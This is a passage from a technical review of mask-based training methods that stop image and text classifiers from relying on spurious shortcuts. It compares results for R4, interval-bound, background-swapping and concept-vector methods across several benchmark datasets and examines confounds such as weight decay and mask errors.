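Rand-R4 did best on the skin lesions, which is surprising because random sampling should give the weakest estimate of the largest gradient. The difference between Rand-R4 and Cert-R4 is within the noise, as Ghitu and colleagues also judge. Adv-R4 did worse than IBP-Ex with the penalty, so a stronger search for large gradients did not reliably produce a better classifier.

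The average accuracies on this dataset are more encouraging. In 2023, the methods mostly traded errors on cancers for errors on harmless lesions without patches, and the mean accuracy over those two groups barely changed. Ghitu and colleagues don't report accuracy for each group, but they describe the average as the mean over all three groups, so we can calculate simple limits on the group accuracies.

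Rand-R4 averaged 87.3%, so even if it classified every patched image correctly, it averaged at least 80.9% over the two groups without patches. The same calculation gives at least 78% for Adv-R4 and Cert-R4. Standard training averaged 82.0%, with 51.7% in its worst group. If that group is the harmless lesions without patches, as in 2023, standard training averaged at most 75.8% over the two patch-free groups. The R4 models therefore seem to have become better at judging the lesions, an improvement that a simple shift in the threshold for a cancer diagnosis would not explain.

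On Salient-ImageNet, Ghitu and colleagues adjusted a pretrained ResNet-18. They ran no interval methods, because the bounds are too loose for a network of that size:

| Method | Accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.1% | 48.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 95.5% | 51.6 |
| Smoothed penalty | 96.4% | 53.4 |
| Rand-R4 | 98.2% | 62.4 |
| Adv-R4 | 99.1% | 68.5 |

Adv-R4 has the highest relative core sensitivity and is as accurate as standard training. But the table has no standard deviations, and the accuracies match whole numbers of errors in a test set of 112 images. If the test set is that size, standard training and Adv-R4 each made one error on the ordinary images, Rand-R4 made two and the gradient penalty made five.

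### Does a stable gradient predict better accuracy?

R4 rests on the idea that the gradient at one point is a poor guide if it can change quickly nearby. Gradient fragility measures how much the input gradient can change within the perturbation set. Ghitu and colleagues compute it as the average width of the certified gradient intervals, separately for the masked and core features:

| Method | Decoy-MNIST, masked | Decoy-MNIST, core | Skin lesions, masked | Skin lesions, core |
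|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 497 | 332 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Gradient penalty | 4.4 | 7.7 | 0.0017 | 0.002 |
| IBP-Ex | 5.6 | 8.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| IBP-Ex + penalty | 3.4 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Rand-R4 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Adv-R4 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Cert-R4 | 0.93 | 39.4 | 0.90 | 1.07 |

The results on Decoy-MNIST fit the theory. Cert-R4 has the most stable gradient on the patch, but its gradient on the digit can still vary. The other methods that use masks stabilise the gradient about equally in both regions.

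The relationship does not hold on the skin lesions. The gradient penalty has by far the lowest fragility but also the lowest average accuracy, 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the penalty made the model insensitive to the whole image. Rand-R4 did best on this dataset, yet its masked gradient is more fragile than that of standard training.

Fragility is an imperfect measure of shortcut use. A linear model that relies completely on a hospital tag has a fragility of zero. A high value can also come from loose intervals, particularly in a network whose training did not tighten them. Cert-R4 directly minimises a quantity computed from the same intervals, so its low fragility on the masked region is partly a result of its training objective.

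Training on prediction bounds also makes gradients more stable. Wicker and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays for pneumonia, perturbing the whole image without masks. Average fragility was 10.2 after standard training and 0.026 after training on an interval bound for the prediction. Training on the gradient bound lowered it about another hundredfold.

That extra stability can reduce accuracy when it applies to every pixel. On handwritten digits, Wicker and colleagues lost about two percentage points of accuracy for each increase of 0.01 in the training budget. On images of blood cells, they lost 20 points. A mask should reduce this loss by leaving the core gradient unconstrained, and a budget near 1 seems unlikely to work without a mask.

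### Swapping words in film reviews

Ghitu and colleagues extended R4 to text, with the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They used 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. They put the word "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In each test review, they inserted one of the two words, chosen at random, at a random position. The mask covers these words and others that an automatic method had identified as spurious.

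Words are discrete, so the perturbations are word swaps and κ doesn't apply. The model is BERT, a pretrained language model that represents each word or word piece as a list of numbers called an embedding. The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss with respect to the spurious words' embeddings.

Rand-R4 replaces spurious words with random words from the same list and takes the largest gradient entries over several attempts. Adv-R4 goes through a review's spurious words in order, replacing each with whichever word from the list produces the largest gradient. This greedy search can miss a combination of words that produces a larger gradient.

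| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 71.4 ± 2.3 | 64.7 ± 19.7 |
| Smoothed penalty | 74.0 ± 3.8 | 68.6 ± 25.3 |
| Rand-R4 | 78.2 ± 3.6 | 74.0 ± 5.4 |
| Adv-R4 | 86.8 ± 2.7 | 83.0 ± 12.3 |

With standard training, the model evidently learned little besides the inserted words. Adv-R4's gain in average accuracy is large compared with the variation between runs. Its worst-group result is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 12.3 points. There is no interval result for comparison because the bounds don't scale to BERT.

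The output bound does not apply here. It requires a small gradient along the whole line between two inputs, but the method computes gradients only at actual words. The model's output could have a hidden step between the embeddings of "spielberg" and "jonah", like the one in the tag model. Adding the worst-case loss over word swaps would check the predictions directly.

The experiment also lacks two simple baselines. If the spurious words are already on a list, a user could delete them from every review or train on copies with the words swapped at random, much as Teso and Kersting did with image patches. Ghitu and colleagues also don't report BERT's accuracy on the unaltered reviews, which would show how much of the lost accuracy Adv-R4 recovered.

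### What happens when the network changes size

Cert-R4's best results depend on a carefully tuned network. Ghitu and colleagues varied the number of layers on the two synthetic image datasets. For Decoy-MNIST, they started with one hidden layer of 512 units and added layers of the same width. For Decoy-DERM, they started with four convolutional and three dense layers, and added or removed one of each at a time.

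Cert-R4's worst-group accuracy dropped rapidly on either side of the original design. Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 declined less, and in some cases, such as with three layers, their worst-group accuracy was 40 points higher than that of IBP-Ex and the gradient penalty.

Cert-R4's gradient fragility stayed close to zero even where its accuracy fell. A stable gradient can still be large, so Ghitu and colleagues go too far in taking this as strong assurance that noise in the masked region will never fool the model. The result does suggest that stabilising the gradient made Cert-R4 worse at the task.

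One plausible cause is the weight λ. Interval bounds usually loosen as layers are added, so the same λ produces a larger penalty in a deeper network and can outweigh the ordinary loss. Ghitu and colleagues suggest that Cert-R4 may need retuning whenever the network changes. If they used the same settings for every network, the experiment measures how well those settings transfer, and retuning might recover some of the lost accuracy.

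## How many masks are needed, and how accurate must they be?

Using small networks, simple synthetic images and artificial decoys, Ghitu and colleagues found that masks for one in five training examples can be enough, and that a mask that is too small does less harm than one that is too large. For several methods, the amount of weight decay mattered much more than the number of masks.

### Where masks come from

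Drawing a mask by hand for every image is the most direct option, but Heo and colleagues call it laborious and often impractical. If the irrelevant feature is systematic or easy to recognise, a program can mark it instead. For example, when a program adds decoys to images, their positions are already known, and a brightly coloured patch is easy to distinguish from skin.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked people to judge neurons instead of images:

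1. They took an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because the neurons of such networks often respond to recognisable visual features.
2. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they chose the five neurons in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the logit.
3. Five workers looked at the five images that activated each neuron most, with heat maps, and decided whether it responded to the main object, a separate object or the background.
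4. The neuron's activation map then served as a soft mask on the 65 images of that class that activated it most.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons to be spurious. The resulting dataset has 52,521 images. To check the masks, other workers compared the five strongest and five weakest of the 65 images for each spurious neuron. For 152 of the 160 neurons (95%), most workers saw the same feature in both sets.

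This checks which feature the masks mark, but not how accurately they outline it. Singla and Feizi note that a mask may cover only part of the feature. A heat map can also highlight two things, such as a cougar and wires. Singla and Feizi considered imprecise masks acceptable for adding mild noise, which leaves the image recognisable. In masked training, a budget of κ = 1 can erase whatever the mask covers, so the same errors matter more.

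The method is cheap. In the later ImageNet study, Singla and colleagues paid 137 workers $0.10 per judgement, and each worker made about 140 judgements. That comes to roughly $1,900 for about 19,200 judgements, the number that would be needed for five workers to judge five neurons for each of the other 768 ImageNet classes. At the same price, having one person check each of a million masks would cost $100,000.

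Pretrained segmentation models remove most of the remaining work of making masks. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) used SAM 3 and a masked autoencoder to separate objects from backgrounds in images that had no masks. These models can find the object, but a person still has to decide that everything else is irrelevant.

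### How many examples need a mask

Examples without a mask still reward the shortcut, so the masked examples have to outweigh them. The two-weight example, with κ = 1 and α = 1, shows how this works. The table gives the average objective when only some of the examples have masks:

| Share of examples with masks | Shortcut model | Core model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.036 | 0.080 |
| 10% | 0.066 | 0.081 |
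| 20% | 0.095 | 0.082 |
| 100% | 0.331 | 0.089 |

The core model has the lower objective once about 15% of the examples have masks, or about 10% with α = 4. The share needed therefore depends on the weight of the masked term, as well as on κ and the shortcut.

Ghitu and colleagues claim that R4, which penalises the largest masked gradient in the box, works with masks on just 20% of the training examples. The main evidence comes from Decoy-MNIST, where they kept all the images and removed a growing share of the masks. Cert-R4's worst-group accuracy hardly changed until no masks were left. Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 also did much better than the gradient penalty and IBP-Ex, which got worse rapidly as masks were removed.

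The 20% figure is therefore best supported for Cert-R4 on Decoy-MNIST, where it still means about 12,000 masks, all marking the same kind of grey patch. On Decoy-DERM, the skin images with an artificial coloured patch, most methods did slightly worse with fewer masks. Ghitu and colleagues did not remove masks from any real-world datasets.

They cite the skin lesion photographs as further support because fewer than half have masks. But the photographs without masks have no patch to mark, so no masks are missing.

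In another experiment, images were removed along with their masks, so the proportion of masked images stayed the same. Cert-R4 lost less than 10% accuracy on both synthetic datasets. This is good evidence that Cert-R4 can work with less data, but it does not show what proportion of the images need masks.

*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) found a similar pattern with a different method, which trains a model to concentrate its explanations inside boxes drawn around objects. Drawing boxes on 10% of the images gave gains similar to drawing them on all images, while 1% gave worse results. The study measured where the explanations pointed and how well the model classified images, but did not directly test what happens when a shortcut fails.

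### Was it the masks or the weight decay?

Ghitu and colleagues first removed masks while keeping the best settings for each method, including its weight decay, fixed. To their surprise, the accuracy of every method that used weight decay barely changed, no matter how many masks remained.

Ghitu and colleagues then varied weight decay and the share of masks together. On Decoy-MNIST, the accuracy of the earlier methods fell quickly when weight decay moved away from its original value, but did not change with the share of masks. Adv-R4 behaved similarly, though it was slightly less sensitive to weight decay. They suggest that weight decay may be the main factor controlling robustness to the shortcut in many earlier methods, or is at least necessary for their results.

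By contrast, Cert-R4's best Decoy-MNIST model used no weight decay, and adding some made little difference. Cert-R4's accuracy collapsed only when there were no masks, so the masks were responsible for its gains on this dataset.

The results on Decoy-DERM were less clear. Most methods did slightly worse with fewer masks, but weight decay still had a large effect, especially for the gradient penalty and its combination with IBP-Ex.

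One possible reason is that the Decoy-MNIST patch represents ten digits as ten shades of grey. To use it, a network must respond sharply to small differences in shade, and weight decay discourages sharp responses. But weight decay does not distinguish spurious features from useful ones. It might even favour a bright tag that is either present or absent, because a network needs only small weights to detect one.

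Because of this finding, the main comparison of mask numbers doesn't show that the earlier methods need more masks. After the first experiment, Ghitu and colleagues reduced weight decay in proportion to the number of masks, so in the published curves a gradient-penalised model with 20% of the masks also has only 20% of its original weight decay. Its rapid decline could come from the weaker weight decay, since the same method hardly changed when weight decay stayed fixed. Cert-R4 used no weight decay, so the reduction didn't affect it.

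A fair comparison would tune weight decay separately for each method and each share of masks, with the same number of trials. It would also include standard training with tuned weight decay and no masks, because Ghitu and colleagues used no regularisation in their standard training. If weight decay alone brought standard training close to the gradient penalty's 85.4% worst-group accuracy on Decoy-MNIST, the masks would explain little of that result. Randomly placed masks of the same size would be another useful control. If they helped as much as the real masks, the benefit would come from general smoothing.

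The 2023 results are less exposed to this problem. Heo and colleagues tuned weight decay for standard training and reused that value for the other methods, except the gradient penalty, for which they tuned it again. Extra weight decay therefore can't explain the gains of PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex, but it may explain some of the gradient penalty's gains. On their harder version of Decoy-MNIST, standard training did little better than guessing even with tuned weight decay, although they don't say which values they tried.

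### Which errors do the most harm

The four-pixel X-ray shows how different errors affect training. The table gives the worst-case loss on image A with κ = 1 for the lung model, the tag model and the model that uses only the first lung pixel:

| What the mask covers | Lung model | First-pixel model | Tag model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tag (correct) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| The tag and the second lung pixel (too large) | 2.13 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
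| The background pixel (misplaced) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| The second lung pixel (misplaced) | 2.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

A mask that is too large penalises legitimate evidence as well as the shortcut. A misplaced mask over empty background is like having no mask. A mask over a core feature, such as the lungs, is worse than no mask, because training then favours a model that relies on a spurious tag over one that relies on the lungs.

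Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 with four kinds of mask error on the two synthetic image datasets. They moved masks far from the patch, shifted them slightly so that they still overlapped it, shrank them, or enlarged them. Enlarging the masks did the most harm, which they attribute to suppressing core features. Moving or shifting the masks also lowered accuracy, especially on Decoy-DERM, where the patches are larger. Shrinking the masks had very little effect.

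The last result is surprising because a shrunken mask can leave the whole shortcut available. Suppose a tag measures 30 by 30 pixels and the mask misses a one-pixel border. A model that gives each of the border's 116 pixels a weight of 3/116 can use the tag as strongly as before, and no perturbation inside the mask would reveal it. The border provides a weaker signal than the whole tag, so a network may learn it more slowly, but it might still learn it on another dataset.

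The 2023 study of explanation boxes gives partial support. Its boxes mark the object, so enlarging them shrinks the region that counts as irrelevant. One of the two losses tested was generally robust to larger boxes, but the other became less effective.

Ghitu and colleagues conclude that practitioners should focus on mask quality rather than quantity. In their experiments, they don't compare the effort of improving a mask with that of adding another. They suggest leaving pixels out of the mask when it is unclear whether they belong to the core features.

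### How well does training tolerate noisy segmentation?

Setpal and Liu provide evidence from larger networks and more realistic images, although their method uses a loss that limits how much the background contributes to the prediction, rather than perturbing the input. They corrupted the masks by rotating them up to 5 degrees, moving them up to 7.5% and resizing them up to 30%. The area shared by the corrupted and original masks was about 50% of the total area they covered together.

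They trained ResNet-50 networks and tested them on unfamiliar backgrounds. In their version of the Waterbirds training set, every bird is on its matching background. ImageNet-BG replaces the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs. Spawrious consists of AI-generated images of four dog breeds, with new combinations of breed and background in the test images. These are the accuracies with their higher-resolution networks:

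| Test set | Standard training | Corrupted masks | Original masks | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 38.4% | 76.1% | 79.1% | 93% |
| ImageNet-BG | 74.7% | 75.2% | 76.8% | 25% |
| Spawrious, easy | 89.0% | 93.1% | 96.5% | 55% |
| Spawrious, medium | 73.4% | 85.6% | 92.4% | 64% |
| Spawrious, hard | 79.8% | 80.6% | 88.7% | 9% |

Setpal and Liu describe the loss in performance from corrupted masks as minor, which is fair for Waterbirds. But on the hardest Spawrious test, the gain fell from 8.9 points to 0.8, which is within the variation between runs. The corrupted masks also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 81.3% to 79.8%, compared with 82.3% for standard training.

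The original masks for ImageNet and Spawrious came from segmentation models, so they already contained some errors. The gains with these masks show that masks don't have to be perfect.

Masked adversarial training might tolerate mask errors less well than Setpal and Liu's method, for two reasons. They apply their masks on a 14 by 14 grid, so an error of a few pixels often makes no difference, whereas masked perturbations apply to individual pixels. The errors in their masks were also random, so they partly average out over many images. A segmentation model that always labels the edge of the object as background would make the same error every time, much like the dilated masks that did the most harm to R4.

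### What if only one class has masks?

In the skin lesion dataset, only images of benign lesions have patches, so only they have masks. During masked training, the network therefore sees disturbed, patch-shaped areas only in benign images. It could learn to treat a disturbed area as a sign that the lesion is benign instead of ignoring the area.

A perfect worst-case search would stop the network from treating disturbed areas as evidence that a lesion is harmless, if κ is large enough for the box to include ordinary skin in place of the patch. For a network that did this, the most damaging change would be to make the area look like ordinary skin, and training would correct the network's response to that change. Avg-Ex is more vulnerable to the problem because random noise almost never looks like ordinary skin. PGD-Ex's protection depends on whether its search finds the change to ordinary skin,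 while a low IBP-Ex bound would rule the problem out for the training images.

A related problem arises with explanation methods, which researchers often evaluate by deleting the pixels an explanation marks as important and measuring how much accuracy falls. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) showed that the shape of the deleted region can itself reveal the class, and that this effect was significant for popular explanation methods on real data. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) warns that segmentation masks can also reveal the class, and avoids this by using masks chosen independently of the image and its label.

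Both studies measure this leakage with mutual information. For a class C and a mask M, it is

I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M | C)

where H(M) is the uncertainty about the mask and H(M | C) is the uncertainty that remains once the class is known. It is zero if the mask reveals nothing about the class.

In the skin lesion dataset, the presence of a mask gives information about an image's class. About 10.5% of all images are cancerous. If half of the non-cancerous images have patches, none of the images with masks are cancerous, compared with about 19% of those without. The mutual information between mask presence and class is then about 0.10 bits, out of 0.49 bits of uncertainty about the class. The patch provides the same information, but a visible trace of the perturbation could preserve it after the patch is gone.

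Networks can also use the outline of a missing region. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compared holes in the shape of the hidden object, such as a pair of sunglasses, with broken-up holes whose shape should reveal little. Of the masking techniques tested, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the object-shaped holes but the highest with the broken-up ones. This suggests that networks using the other techniques got some of their answers from the outline. None of these studies tested masked training.

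The evidence from the skin lesions is indirect. Accuracy dropped when Heo and colleagues replaced the patches with a mean colour. This would happen if the networks had learned that a disturbed area means "benign", but also if they had kept using the patch. Networks trained with the gradient penalty, which does not disturb the images, were as accurate on the patched images as those trained with PGD-Ex, so leaked information is not needed to explain high accuracy on those images.

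The most dangerous error would be classifying a cancer as benign because there is a patch beside it. The usual test images can't reveal this error, and worst-group accuracy doesn't cover it, because the dataset has no cancerous images with patches. A direct test would add patches, or patch-shaped noise, to cancerous test images and measure whether the predictions move towards "benign". Neither Heo and colleagues nor Ghitu and colleagues report such a test.

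A simple precaution would be to give the cancerous images masks too, with similar shapes and positions, over skin away from the lesion. Perturbed areas would then appear in both classes. The harder Decoy-MNIST already has this property, because every image has a mask over a randomly chosen half.

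## What can a mask not fix, and what are the alternatives?

Even an exact mask can only mark regions of the input, so it can't isolate a shortcut that isn't confined to a region, such as overall color or object size. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested both kinds in medical microscopy. In Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images, one hospital's images are pinker and another's are more purple. When they sampled the images so that 98% of each class came from the hospital associated with that class, a standard network's worst-group accuracy was 9.2%. Their other collection shows ovarian follicles, whose maturity the network must judge from their layers of cells. About 80% of the growing follicles are large and 83% of the immature ones are small, so a network can use size instead.

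The pink cast affects every pixel, including those that show the cancer, and size is a property of the follicle. A mask that covered either shortcut would also cover the core features. Training would then need a tiny budget κ, because a large change could erase the signs of disease along with the colour.

The four-pixel X-ray shows what is missing. Suppose that one hospital's scanner brightens every pixel by the same amount. These two models give the same outputs on the original training images:

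- Lung model: s = 4(x₁ + x₂) − 4
- Contrast model: s = 4(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃) − 3.2

If every pixel rises by 0.2, the lung model's logit rises by 1.6 and the contrast model's stays the same, because the contrast model compares the lungs with the background. No mask favours the contrast model for this stability, and a mask over the background pixel would penalise it.

If the form of the shortcut is known, training can search over variations of the shortcut instead of over pixels. For exposure, the inner maximisation would have a single variable, the amount added to the whole image. This approach requires someone to know in advance that exposure is the problem and be able to simulate it.

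### Shortcuts that nobody marked

Suppressing one shortcut can make a model do worse on inputs where another shortcut fails. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) describes this effect using images of cars with two shortcuts: the background and an object that appears with the car. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a simple linear model.

In Alavi's model, each feature adds to or subtracts from a score for the correct label. If a feature matches the label in a share ρ of the training examples, the size of its contribution is log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). The prediction is correct if the total score is above zero. Training on examples with a randomised shortcut removes that shortcut's contribution and leaves the others unchanged.

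Suppose the core feature has a vote of 2, a hospital tag 1.5 and the exposure 3. These features agree with the label in about 88%, 82% and 95% of training images. The table gives the total vote when the core feature points to the correct label:

| Test images | No shortcut removed | Tag removed | Exposure removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag and exposure both agree with the label | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Only the tag disagrees | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
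| Only the exposure disagrees | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Both disagree | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Removing the tag turns the third row from correct to wrong, because the tag had been helping to outvote the misleading exposure on those images. The exposure's vote is still 3, so accuracy on such a group can drop without the model relying more on the remaining shortcut.

Removing only the exposure lets the model classify every row correctly, because the core feature outweighs the tag. A mask can't do this, because it can cover the tag but not the exposure.

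Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, even when it harms individual groups. In simulations with logistic regression, 98.4% of the predicted drops occurred. When only half of the training examples had a randomised shortcut, 35% did, because the shortcut kept some of its weight. Masked training also includes a loss on the unaltered examples, so the effect may be weaker there too.

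Alavi also trained deep networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a border, a colour tint and a faint grating. According to the abstract, some groups again got worse while worst-group accuracy did not fall. A mask could cover the patch and the border, but the tint also colours the animal.

Even researchers looking for shortcuts can find unmarked ones they did not expect. Delzer and Bender grouped images by heat maps of what their networks relied on, hoping to recover the shortcuts they had planted. In the tissue images, the clearest group was a few pictures partly covered by a black bar, which all happened to belong to one class. In photographs of faces, where gender was the intended shortcut for hair colour, the groups often matched background colour.

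The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual tests share this limitation, because they check whether a model avoids the known shortcuts but not whether it now uses relevant features.

### Pixel changes and realistic changes

In a hospital, a tag may be missing, be in a different place or have a different design. A masked perturbation instead changes each pixel separately, and most of the resulting images don't look like anything a scanner would produce.

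This objection has a good answer when κ spans the full range of pixel values, because the box then contains everything the region could show, including every realistic tag. If the worst-case loss is low, the loss is low for all of them. Realism matters more for Avg-Ex, whose random noise almost never resembles a missing tag, and for PGD-Ex when its search fails to find the worst case.

The reply doesn't apply to changes that cross the edge of the mask. For example, a larger tag would cover pixels that the training held fixed, and a new background can change the light on the object in front of it.

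Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, trained networks against small pixel changes, then tested them with an attack that uses an image generator to make more coherent changes. Accuracy fell substantially for all the methods they compared as the attack grew stronger, although their own usually did best. The attack could change the whole image, so these results don't show how well masked training handles a new tag.

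### Deleting the masked region

A more direct use of the mask is to delete the region from every image, both in training and in use. For a given mask, the region's contents then cannot affect the model's answer. This requires no budget, search or bound, but the outline of the deleted region can still reveal the class.

The drawback of deletion is that every new image needs a mask too. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, decided against deletion because it requires a reliable way to find the object in each new image and adds computation to every prediction.

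Deleting the region only during training is risky. In a linear model of the four-pixel X-ray, the gradient for the tag's weight is proportional to the tag's value. If that value is always 0, the gradient is also 0, and the weight stays at its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. A tag in a new image then shifts the prediction by an arbitrary amount.

Setpal and Liu tested a method that trains on the object alone. With their higher-resolution network, it reached 64.4% accuracy on birds against unfamiliar backgrounds, compared with 38.4% for standard training. On familiar backgrounds, it reached 92.3%, compared with 98.5%. Removing the background during training improved accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds but still left a large gap between the two kinds of background.

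### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

Roder and Schweighofer's own method, AutoBackSwap, replaces the background instead of deleting it:

1. People label coarse patches of a few hundred images as object or background, and a small network learns to do the same for the rest.
2. An image generator fills the hole that each object leaves in its background.
3. During training, the program pastes each object onto a randomly chosen background and keeps the object's label. It also resizes, moves and rotates the object.

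The classifier needs no mask once training is over. On the waterbird and landbird images, Roder and Schweighofer labelled patches in 287 images. They trained once on the full set, which includes 240 birds on mismatched backgrounds, and once without those birds. The comparison includes deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains a network's last layer on equal numbers from each group, and a method by Chang and colleagues from 2021 that needs a mask for every image. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

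| Method | With mismatched birds | Without mismatched birds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

Group DRO and DFR depend on examples in which the shortcut fails, so they do no better than standard training when there are none. A mask marks the shortcut without needing such examples, which is why PGD-Ex could work on Decoy-MNIST, where the decoy indicates the correct label in every training image.

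The results were less uniform on Spawrious, the AI-generated dog pictures. AutoBackSwap scored best among the trained classifiers on nine of twelve measures. But its worst-group accuracy was about the same as standard training's on the easiest task (88.9% against 89.1%) and slightly below that of Chang and colleagues' method on the hardest (64.3% against 66.7%).

Like Avg-Ex, background swapping minimises an average loss, but each swap changes the whole background at once, so its effects don't cancel out as those of independent pixel noise do. A worst-case version could try several backgrounds for each object and train on the one with the highest loss.

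The filled-in area doesn't need to look very realistic. Filling the hole with the image generator gave the best worst-group accuracy, but using the image's average pixel value instead lowered it by only about two percentage points. A constant colour or random noise did worse. Most of the pasted background is real in every case, so this result doesn't show that noise could replace the whole background.

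The same procedure might help with the skin lesions, where only harmless lesions have coloured patches. Pasting patches beside cancerous lesions would add the combination missing from the training set. The patches would have to leave the lesion untouched, because an edit that alters the core feature but keeps the label teaches the network a wrong association. In one of Alavi's simulations, where an uncovered shortcut matched every label, a single such error among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Regularisation made the model less sensitive to these errors.

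### Turning background evidence against the model

Setpal and Liu change the loss and leave the images alone. In a ResNet, the last convolutional layer divides the image into a grid, and each logit is a sum of contributions from the grid's cells. For a cell i and a wrong class k, let Cᵢₖ be the cell's contribution to the correct class's logit minus its contribution to class k's. Ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the sums of these differences:

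ℓ = log(1 + Σₖ exp(−Σᵢ Cᵢₖ))

The context-regularised loss replaces −Cᵢₖ with its absolute value, |Cᵢₖ|, in every background cell. Background evidence for the correct class then raises the loss as much as it used to lower it, while evidence against the correct class raises the loss as before. The network can lower this part of the loss only by bringing the background's contribution closer to zero.

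In the two-weight example, the shortcut model gets a contribution of 1 from the core input and 3 from the masked one, and its loss rises from 0.018 to 2.127. The core model gets contributions of 3 and 0.2, and its loss rises from 0.040 to 0.059. The two higher values equal the masked worst-case losses at κ = 2, where the perturbation reverses the sign of the masked input. For this linear model, the new loss gives the same result as a worst-case search without running one.

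The match doesn't hold in deep networks. Each cell in the last layer draws on a wide area of the image, so a cell over the bird can contain information about the water behind it. Setpal and Liu prove that a last-layer cell whose differences are all zero doesn't influence the prediction, but the pixels beneath that cell can still affect the prediction through neighbouring cells.

Their results on Hard-ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong background clues, suggest that some reliance on the background remains. The object fills only about 14% of the average image in this set. When they covered the object in grey, a standard network still named the right class 81.2% of the time. The new loss reduced this to 37.1%, which is still well above the 7% or so expected from guessing. The network may have used the background, the outline of the grey area or both. The new loss also reduced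 accuracy on the ordinary images from 95.8% to 88.5%.

Setpal and Liu note that the method doesn't naturally extend to vision transformers, because attention mixes information from different parts of the image.

### Attacking every pixel while guiding the explanation

Chen and colleagues' method, explanation-guided adversarial training (EGAT), combines full-image attacks with a target for the model's explanations. Its loss adds three terms to the ordinary one:

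- The first penalises changes in the prediction and the heat map when PGD perturbs the whole image.
- The second penalises differences between the heat map and a guide map that marks where the model should look.
- The third trains on blends of two images from the same class and encourages compact heat maps.

A human mask could serve as the guide map, but by default the method uses a greyscale copy of the image. This requires no annotation, but it leaves out human judgement about what is relevant. On a chest X-ray, a white metal tag would be among the brightest parts of the guide, so the training could direct the model towards that shortcut.

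EGAT makes models much more resistant to small adversarial changes. On one photograph dataset, its accuracy was 98.2% under PGD attacks that changed pixels by up to 2% of their range, compared with 77.4% for the next best method. The guidance term contributed little to this gain, since accuracy was still 97.3% without it. On two other datasets, removing the term slightly improved accuracy under attack.

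The guide made more difference on new kinds of images. Chen and colleagues trained a network on one photo collection and tested it on three others, where replacing the greyscale guides with human-made ones raised accuracy by 2.0, 6.4 and 10.2 percentage points. This supports using human masks, but it doesn't test whether the network resists a marked shortcut. Changes of 2% of the pixel range are also far too small to erase a tag or a coloured patch.

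They also derive a limit on how much the output can change when only the background changes. The proof treats the explanation as the model's input gradient, but the experiments mainly use Grad-CAM, a coarse heat map computed from a late layer. Steady heat maps therefore don't guarantee a small limit.

### Marking a direction instead of a region

For a colour cast or an exposure shift, the equivalent of a mask is a direction in the network's latent space, the space of its internal activations. Someone labels which images have the shortcut. A program then compares the activations of images with and without it at a chosen layer, usually within one class so that class differences don't affect the result. The direction v that separates the two groups is a concept activation vector.

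Delzer and Bender tested two ways of using it. Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) removes the variation along v. If a is the vector of activations, v has length 1, and z is the average activation of images without the shortcut, the network replaces a with

a − v · (vᵀ(a − z))

Every image then has the same value along v, so later layers can't use v to tell images apart. The network must also apply this step to new images, but it doesn't need a mask or shortcut label for them.

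Right-reason class artifact compensation (RR-ClArC) adds the gradient penalty λ(vᵀ∇ₐs)² to the loss, where s is the logit and a the activations. This shrinks the logit's slope only along v, rather than along every marked pixel as the original penalty does.

In the exposure example, with raw pixels as the activations, brightening the whole image is a step along v = (½, ½, ½, ½). The lung model's gradient is (4, 4, 0, 0), so its slope along v is 4 and its penalty is 16λ. The contrast model's gradient is (4, 4, −8, 0), so its slope and penalty are both zero. The penalty therefore favours the contrast model, which no pixel mask could do.

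RR-ClArC has the same weakness as the pixel version, because it measures the slope only at the training images. A natural extension would move the activations along v by up to a set limit and train on the highest loss. Both methods also assume that the shortcut lies along a single straight direction, separate from the core features. If the direction is wrong, they may suppress useful evidence.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) instead uses an image generator to make a small, realistic change to each picture that flips the model's answer. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then judges whether the correct answer has changed too, which doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance. If the correct answer is the same, the altered picture joins the training set with its original label. The search resembles an adversarial attack restricted to plausible images, but it looks for a small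 change that flips the answer rather than the highest loss within a budget.

### How do these correction methods compare?

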